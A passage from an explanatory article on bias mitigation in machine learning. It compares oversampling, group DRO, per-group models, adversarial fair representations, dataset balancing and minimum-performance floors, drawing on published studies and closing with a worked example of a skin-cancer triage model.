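| Ordinary training | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Oversampling Black subjects | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Weighting errors by group size | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 |

Oversampling almost closed the gap while barely worsening predictions for White subjects. Surprisingly, weighting made matters worse, although both methods give the two groups equal influence overall. Lee and colleagues suggest that weighting reduced the larger group's influence on training, but that would apply to oversampling too. A more likely reason is that, without oversampling, most training batches contain no Black subjects. The network then learns almost nothing from most batches and changes abruptly when a Black subject appears. The result for group DRO is harder to interpret because it used a different loss function.

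The success of oversampling did not carry over to another hospital. For 54 Black and 30 White patients in London, ordinary training produced scores of 0.879 and 0.886, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. Oversampling therefore had little disparity to reduce, and it slightly lowered both scores.

Lee and colleagues also tried to address the cause of the disparity. They had earlier found that much of the difference between the groups' scans lay outside the heart, so they used one network to locate the heart and a second to outline it in a cropped image. In the original data, this raised the median score to 0.959 for White subjects and 0.937 for Black subjects. At the London hospital, cropping combined with oversampling produced scores of 0.928 and 0.920, respectively. Both groups scored much higher than under ordinary training, but the gap between them was about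 the same.

### Separate models for each group

A separate model for each group can fit patterns that a shared model gets wrong, but it has fewer examples to learn from. Chen and colleagues reported, as a preliminary result, that fitting a separate classifier to each group raised the error for both groups. They attributed the increase to the smaller samples.

Whether training a separate model for each group helps depends on how different the groups are and how much data each has. Suppose a shared model adds 6 points of bias to group B's error, the irreducible error is 5%, and the remaining error is n^(−0.5), where n is the total number of examples a model is trained on. With 900 examples from group A and 100 from group B, the shared model's error for group B is 14.2%, and a separate model's is 15%. If group B has 400 examples instead, the shared model's error for that group is 13.8%, and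 the separate model's is 10%.

*The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) compared separate skin-image models for three ranges of skin tone with a shared model trained on a balanced mix. The separate models had higher AUCs for all three groups, and the AUCs differed less between groups. This suggests that skin tone affects what a model needs to learn about skin disease. The comparison does not show that separate models would beat one trained on every available image.

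Some methods combine the two approaches. *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) uses a regression with effects common to all patients and adjustments for particular groups. This method suits small groups that are partly similar to the rest, because the model can estimate the common effects from all patients' data. It is designed to be easy to interpret, and the paper advises against it for developers whose only goal is the highest possible accuracy.

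*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) trains specialised models for each group and tests them on held-out data. It considers only combinations of models in which no group does worse than under ordinary training, and chooses the one with the smallest gap in accuracy. This prevents levelling down on the held-out data, but if a group is very small, the choice may still reflect chance.

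### When group labels are missing or misleading

Most of these methods require data on group membership, which developers often lack. Some methods instead infer which examples need attention. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a study of medical images without group labels, describes several, including Just Train Twice. This method trains a model briefly, treats the examples the model gets wrong as stand-ins for minority groups, and trains again with more weight on them. But a model also gets examples wrong because their labels are mistaken or their outcomes are unpredictable, and giving those examples more weight doesn't help anyone.

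Wang, Wu and He's FairIF method needs group labels only for a small validation set, separate from the training data. It first trains a model in the ordinary way, then estimates how the true positive and true negative rates in each group would change if each training example counted slightly more or less. It chooses weights that should make these rates equal across groups in the validation set, and retrains the model. In Wang and colleagues' tests on synthetic and real data, this improved fairness with little or no loss of accuracy. FairIF reduces the privacy problem, but the validation set must still contain enough people from the smallest group to measure the model's error for that group reliably.

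Group labels don't have to be perfect to be useful. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted them in experiments on images and text. Group DRO and resampling (drawing equally from each group) began to perform worse when more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but still beat ordinary training when half were corrupted.

Choosing the wrong groups did more harm. Alloula and colleagues based their experiments on a real case in which a chest X-ray model performed better for one sex, and balancing the sexes in the training data did not help. Researchers later traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease and which were not equally common in men and women. Alloula and colleagues built the same kind of misleading sign into four datasets. In their X-rays, the sign was a pacemaker, which the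 model associated with fluid around the lungs and which misled it more often for one sex.

Average accuracy for the worse-served group was 70.5% under ordinary training. It fell to 69.4% when group DRO and resampling used the groups between which the gap appeared, such as men and women, but rose to 77.9% when they used groups defined by the misleading feature and the correct label. Just Train Twice also needed group labels to select the final model, and its success also depended on the choice of groups. Alloula and colleagues advise developers not to use these methods if they don't know whether the available group labels are related to the cause of the errors.

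## What happens when a remedy is used on the other class

An engineer who mistakes one class of unfairness for the other may choose a remedy that does nothing or creates a new disparity. The second risk is clearest when engineers equalise selection rates in a system that mainly needs to be accurate, such as a diagnostic test.

### Equal selection rates with unequal base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the limit mentioned earlier: under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates. For yes/no predictions, the proof comes down to three steps:

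1. A group's selection rate minus its base rate equals its wrongful approvals minus its wrongful refusals, while its error rate is the sum of the two. The error rate is therefore at least as large as the distance between the selection rate and the base rate.
2. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same selection rate, s. The error in A is at least the distance from A's base rate to s, and the error in B is at least the distance from B's base rate to s.
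3. Going from one base rate to the other by way of s is never shorter than going directly. So the two errors add up to at least the difference in base rates.

Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay a loan. The table shows the lowest errors a perfectly informed lender could achieve. The last column is for an applicant pool that is 90% group A.

| Share approved in each group | Lowest error in A | Lowest error in B | Lowest overall error |
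|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 37% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 27% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 3% |

Without the parity requirement, this lender would make no errors. If it approves 45% of each group, it wrongly refuses 15% of group A and wrongly approves 15% of group B. If it approves 60% of each, all the errors fall on group B, which creates a quality disparity of 30 points. Ordinary training with a parity constraint would favour the 60% rate, because group A is much larger. Overall accuracy would then be 97%, so an engineer who looked only at that figure could miss the disparity.

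Partial parity forces less error. If the selection rates may differ by 10 points, the two errors must add up to at least 20 points instead of 30. The theorem also assumes that the labels are correct. If the recorded base rates differ because past lenders were prejudiced, some of these "errors" are correct predictions compared against wrong labels, so the theorem is an argument against demographic parity only where the labels are reliable.

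Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on the Adult census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. They published the sum of the two groups' error rates and the gap between them, which together give each group's error rate.

| Weight on hiding gender | Error, men | Error, women | Gap in error | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 8.0% | 11.5 points | 18.9 points |
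| 5 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 10.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 23.6% | 12.4% | 11.2 points | 2.8 points |

At a weight of 5, the method worked well against unequal selection rates, with a small loss of accuracy for both groups, but it did almost nothing about unequal accuracy. Raising the weight to 50 added about 3 points of error in each group and barely changed the gap in either selection rates or accuracy. The theorem doesn't explain most of this loss of accuracy, since at that weight it requires the two groups' errors to add up to at least 16.9 points, and they added up to 36.

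### When both groups need the same decision rule

Hiding group membership can also bring error rates closer together. Zhao and Gordon prove a ceiling on the gap:

gap in error ≤ noise in A + noise in B + distance between the groups' features + disagreement between their best rules

The distance runs from 0 (the features have the same distribution in both groups) to 1 (no overlap). The disagreement is the share of people for whom the best rules for groups A and B would give different predictions. If the noise is 2% in each group, the disagreement is 1% and the distance is 0.3, the gap could be as large as 35 points. If training then aligns the two groups' representations completely without changing the noise or the disagreement, the gap can be at most 5 points.

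This is good news mainly for groups that have similar base rates and need the same rule. With the backwards feature from earlier, the best rules for the two groups were opposites, and the gap in error was 80 points. Yet the feature was "yes" for half of each group, so the distance was already zero and an adversary would have found nothing to remove.

The ceiling also can't fall below the difference in base rates, because the same four terms limit how far apart the base rates can be. On the Adult data that difference is 19.7 points, but the gap in error was only 11.5 points before any treatment, so the theorem gave no reason to expect an improvement.

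The version of adversarial training with a separate adversary for each label does better. If it achieves equalized odds, Zhao and colleagues show that the remaining gap is

gap in error = difference in base rates × | false positive rate − false negative rate |

A model that makes both kinds of mistake equally often also satisfies accuracy parity, even when base rates differ. To push a model towards this, the method gives positive and negative labels equal total weight when counting errors, however rare one label is. On the Adult data, it nearly eliminated the gap in error between groups, which stayed at around 12 points with the other methods tested. But total error rose considerably, because the quarter of people with high incomes had as much influence as everyone else combined. On the COMPAS data, where the two labels are about equally common, the method lost less accuracy than the other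 methods for learning fair representations.

### Removing group information from medical images

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, reach a broader negative result, which applies even when base rates are equal. They define two properties that a fair representation should have:

- It is effective if it leaves out information about the group that ordinary training would have included.
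- It is harmless if it keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the labels in the test data.

A method that removes group information from a representation can't be both effective and harmless if the training and test data come from the same distribution. With enough data, ordinary training includes group information only if it helps to predict the label. An effective method therefore removes information that would also have helped on the test data, so removing it makes predictions worse.

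The proof assumes an ideal learner. A real network trained on limited data can pick up irrelevant features, so removing some of them might in principle help a little, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues showed no sign of this. They used two datasets of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of retinal photographs. Some datasets recorded more than one protected attribute, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. Varying the method, the version of the data and the random starting point brought the total to 660 training runs. When the training and test data matched, adversarial training was about as accurate as ordinary training or less accurate, for both groups in all 11 combinations.

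The team then damaged the training data for one group and tested the networks on undamaged data. To imitate the three causal mechanisms described earlier, they dropped examples to change how common the disease was, corrupted images to change how it looked, or altered labels. Adversarial training helped the disadvantaged group only when the images had been corrupted and a network could easily tell the groups apart. It offered little benefit with the other two kinds of damage. When group membership was hard to detect from the images, adversarial training made predictions substantially worse for both groups, possibly because the signs of group membership in those images overlap with the signs of disease, so a network can't discard one without losing some of the other.

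The exception is narrow in practice, because a hospital would have to know that its training images were distorted for one group and that the distortion would not be present when the model was used. Jones and colleagues point out that developers who had an undistorted dataset to test on could train on it instead.

A change in the data also undermines the only guarantee of fair representation learning, demographic parity. Suppose a representation reduces every loan applicant to type 1 or type 2, and half of each group is type 1. Any model that uses this representation will approve both groups at the same rate. At another branch, 80% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B are type 1, so a model that approves only type 1 will approve group A at a rate 40 points higher. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner et al., 2021) proves that the only models that keep demographic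 parity under every such change are those that give everyone the same answer. Fair representation learning can therefore improve accuracy only when the data change, and demographic parity is then no longer guaranteed.

### Balanced data that leave discrimination in place

The opposite mistake is to treat outcome discrimination by collecting data. Du and colleagues list data collection as a remedy for both classes. But for discrimination via representation, the aim is to make each label equally common in every group, on the theory that unequal label frequencies cause part of the discrimination.

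The main evidence for their warning that balancing may fail comes from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018). Wang and colleagues trained networks to name the objects in one set of photographs (COCO) and the actions in another (imSitu). They then trained a second network to predict the gender of the person in the photograph from the first network's output alone. For comparison, they also had it predict gender from the correct labels, with enough random errors added to match the first network's accuracy. They call the difference between the two success rates bias amplification, which is another meaning of that term. Finally, they discarded photographs until men and women appeared about equally often with each label.

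| | COCO, all photographs | COCO, balanced | imSitu, all photographs | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of men | 16,225 | 3,078 | 14,199 | 7,342 |
| Photographs of women | 6,601 | 3,078 | 10,102 | 7,342 |
| Gender guessed from correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Gender guessed from predictions | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Bias amplification | 9.9 points | 10.4 points | 20.5 points | 21.6 points |
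| Accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

After balancing, guessing gender from the correct labels was little better than chance, which is 50%. The predictions still revealed a lot about gender, and amplification did not fall. Balancing did help on COCO, where gender could be guessed correctly from the predictions 7 points less often than before. But accuracy fell by 11 points, mostly because so few photographs were left. Balancing also removed more than half the photographs of women, who were already the smaller group. This remedy for outcome discrimination therefore removed data that a remedy for quality disparity would try to add.

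Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on things in the photographs that nobody had labelled and so nobody could balance. Their example is children, who appear more often with women and more often in cooking scenes. Suppose a balanced dataset has 400 photographs:

| | Women cooking | Women not cooking | Men cooking | Men not cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
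| With children | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

Cooking appears in 100 of the 160 photographs with children and 100 of the 240 without. A model that can detect only children will predict cooking whenever a child is present, which means for 60% of the women and 20% of the men. It is right about 60% of each group, so comparing accuracy would not reveal the disparity. Adding more photographs in the same proportions would not change the model.

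The chest drains and ECG wires in the X-ray case described earlier caused a similar problem. Developers have to find such features before they can balance them.

Adversarial training did better than balancing in Wang and colleagues' experiments. With all the COCO photographs, it cut amplification to 4.6 points and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. On imSitu, it cut amplification to 6.6 points and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Combining it with balanced data cut amplification further, to 2.5 points on COCO and 4.6 on imSitu, but discarding photographs to balance the data greatly lowered accuracy. Adversarial training suited this problem because it targets information about the group, which was the cause. Jones and colleagues' result would also lead us to expect the small loss of accuracy.

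### Levelling down

A remedy can close a gap between groups without helping anyone, which is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes this to the usual definition of fairness in machine learning, which is to shrink the gap between groups with as little loss of accuracy as possible. The medical test described earlier found 180 of 200 cases in group A and 100 of 200 in group B. A hospital could achieve equal opportunity by ignoring the positive results for 80 of the 180 cases found in group A, but 80 more people would then go untreated and group B would gain nothing.

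Training a model to be fairer can make it less accurate for every group without anyone noticing. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) compared fairness methods on photographs of celebrities, with sex as the protected attribute. The methods included oversampling, adversarial training, penalties for unequal error rates and training on synthetic images. Averaged over the 13 facial attributes that the networks had to recognise, every existing method they tested lowered accuracy for both the worse-served and the better-served group. In most cases the measured gap shrank, because the better-served group lost more accuracy.

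One explanation is that a large network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, which leaves a penalty for unequal errors with nothing to correct. The same problem weakens group DRO. The gap in errors between groups appears only on new photographs and comes from variance, which more varied examples of the worse-served group can reduce. But anything that makes predictions noisier also tends to narrow the gap, because random guessing satisfies equalized odds.

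Zietlow and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make new training examples, producing faces that lie between a photograph and a few similar ones with the same label. In one experiment, they divided people into four groups by sex and correct label, and trained on 160,000 photographs. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In another experiment, with 10,000 photographs and two groups, accuracy for the worse-served group rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 points to 25.0, making the model less fair by that measure. The researchers recommend that developers judge a model by its error for the worst-served group and collect more data from that group.

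The earlier successes of oversampling on heart scans and of group DRO with early stopping show that levelling down can be avoided. The results of Zietlow and colleagues also come from a single dataset of faces. But they show that reporting smaller gaps and slightly lower accuracy is not enough, because a model can produce those figures either by shifting errors from one group to another or by becoming worse for everyone.

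*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that adjusting cut-offs to reach equalized odds lowered performance by a similar amount in every group it examined. This is partly because each group's scores limit the combinations of true and false positive rates it can reach, and a model with equal rates can't exceed the limit of the group whose scores are least informative. By the paper's measure, however, fairness gains also hid a decline in 55% of comparisons between ordinary models that differed only in their random starting points. An auditor therefore needs to know how much results vary by chance before attributing a decline to the remedy.

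Something similar can happen outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta adjusts who sees certain advertisements, such as those for jobs, so that the audience more closely matches a target mix of people. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real advertisements. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it also made the advertisements more expensive to deliver, so fewer people saw them. The settlement's measures would not detect this, because they don't require the total audience to stay the same size.

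### Floors instead of gaps

If the problem comes from targeting gaps between groups, developers can instead set a minimum standard for every group. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets them do this directly. In one example with skin images, it finds the most accurate set of cut-offs that detects at least 70% of cases in each group. Meeting this minimum doesn't require lowering the detection rate of a group already above 70%, but the rate could still fall. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a stricter variant that gives each group its own baseline and rules out any solution that puts a group below its baseline.

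Choosing a better quantity to equalise is not enough on its own. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) considers fairness criteria based on the share of people in each group who end up well enough off. Requiring these shares to be equal can lower the share in every group. The paper contrasts this with judging a model by the accuracy of its worst-served group, where lowering everyone's accuracy would count as a failure.

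Setting a minimum for one rate can increase another kind of error. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested remedies on a system that warns universities about students who may be struggling, where "positive" means that a student is on track. One method satisfied equal opportunity for gender by classing almost everyone as on track, which raised the true positive rate to at least 99.5% in every gender group. The share of struggling students wrongly classed as on track rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. Those students would not appear on their advisers' lists, so the fairer model was much worse at identifying students who needed help.

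Floors also assume that there are enough resources for everyone. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that if being selected is a benefit, the simplest way to level up is to select everyone. A clinic with only 100 appointments can't do that. If it gives ten more appointments to group B, it must give ten fewer to group A, whichever model it uses. A better model could still direct the 100 appointments to sicker patients in both groups, so scarcity doesn't justify a loss of accuracy.

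Some models also don't need a remedy, and applying one can increase the difference it was meant to reduce. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied a tool that adjusts cut-offs in eight evaluations from different fields. The tool usually reduced the difference in selection rates greatly where it was wide. In an agricultural dataset where the rates differed by only 0.9 points, the tool raised the difference to 3.1 points.

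### Four questions before choosing a remedy

Since a remedy for the wrong problem can do harm, an engineer should first ask:

1. Which rates differ between the groups?
2. Are the labels reliable for both groups?
3. Will the data in use resemble the training data?
4. Does the gap shrink as the training data grow?

Suppose a skin clinic uses a model to decide which patients need an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. The clinic checks the model on 1,000 patients from each of two groups.

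| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 40 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy patients not flagged | 810 | 810 |

The model misses twice as many cancers in group B, but the selection rates and overall error rates show only small gaps. The selection rates are 17% and 15%, a ratio of 0.88, which passes the usual threshold of 0.8. The overall error rates are 11% and 13%. The false positive rates are equal, so the extra missed cancers mean the model is worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in group B. A lower cut-off would find more cancers there only by raising more false alarms. If group B also had fewer false alarms, its scores might simply be lower, and a different cut-off might be enough.

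All these rates depend on the records, so the clinic asks doctors to re-examine 300 patients from each group who are recorded as healthy. The doctors find three cancers in each sample. That suggests about nine unrecorded cancers among the 900 "healthy" patients in each group, so the records are imperfect but not noticeably worse for group B. If the doctors had found 15 cancers in group B's sample, the clinic would have had to correct its labels first, because a model trained on more of the same records would learn to miss the same patients.

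Next, the clinic checks where the photographs came from and finds that both groups were photographed with the same cameras, which it will keep using. By Jones and colleagues' argument, removing information about the group is therefore more likely to reduce accuracy than to improve it. Adversarial training might help if most of group B's photographs came from an old camera that blurred the image and the clinic were about to replace it, because the training data would then contain a distortion that future data would not. A network would also have to be able to tell the groups apart easily, and taking new photographs would be safer.

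Finally, the clinic retrains the model on different numbers of photographs from group B, keeping those from group A fixed, and tests each version on the same patients. The model misses 60% of group B's cancers when trained on 250 photographs, 48% with 500 and 40% with 1,000. These figures fit a learning curve that levels off at about 20%, the model's miss rate for group A, and predicts 30% with 4,000 photographs. If the three figures had been 42%, 41% and 40%, the clinic would have done better to look for a different type of model or for information that a photograph doesn't contain.

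The clinic should therefore collect more photographs from group B. Three points are weak evidence for a forecast, so it should add the photographs in stages and measure again after each stage. It should keep a new version of the model only if that version finds more cancers in group B without missing more in group A or raising more false alarms in either group.
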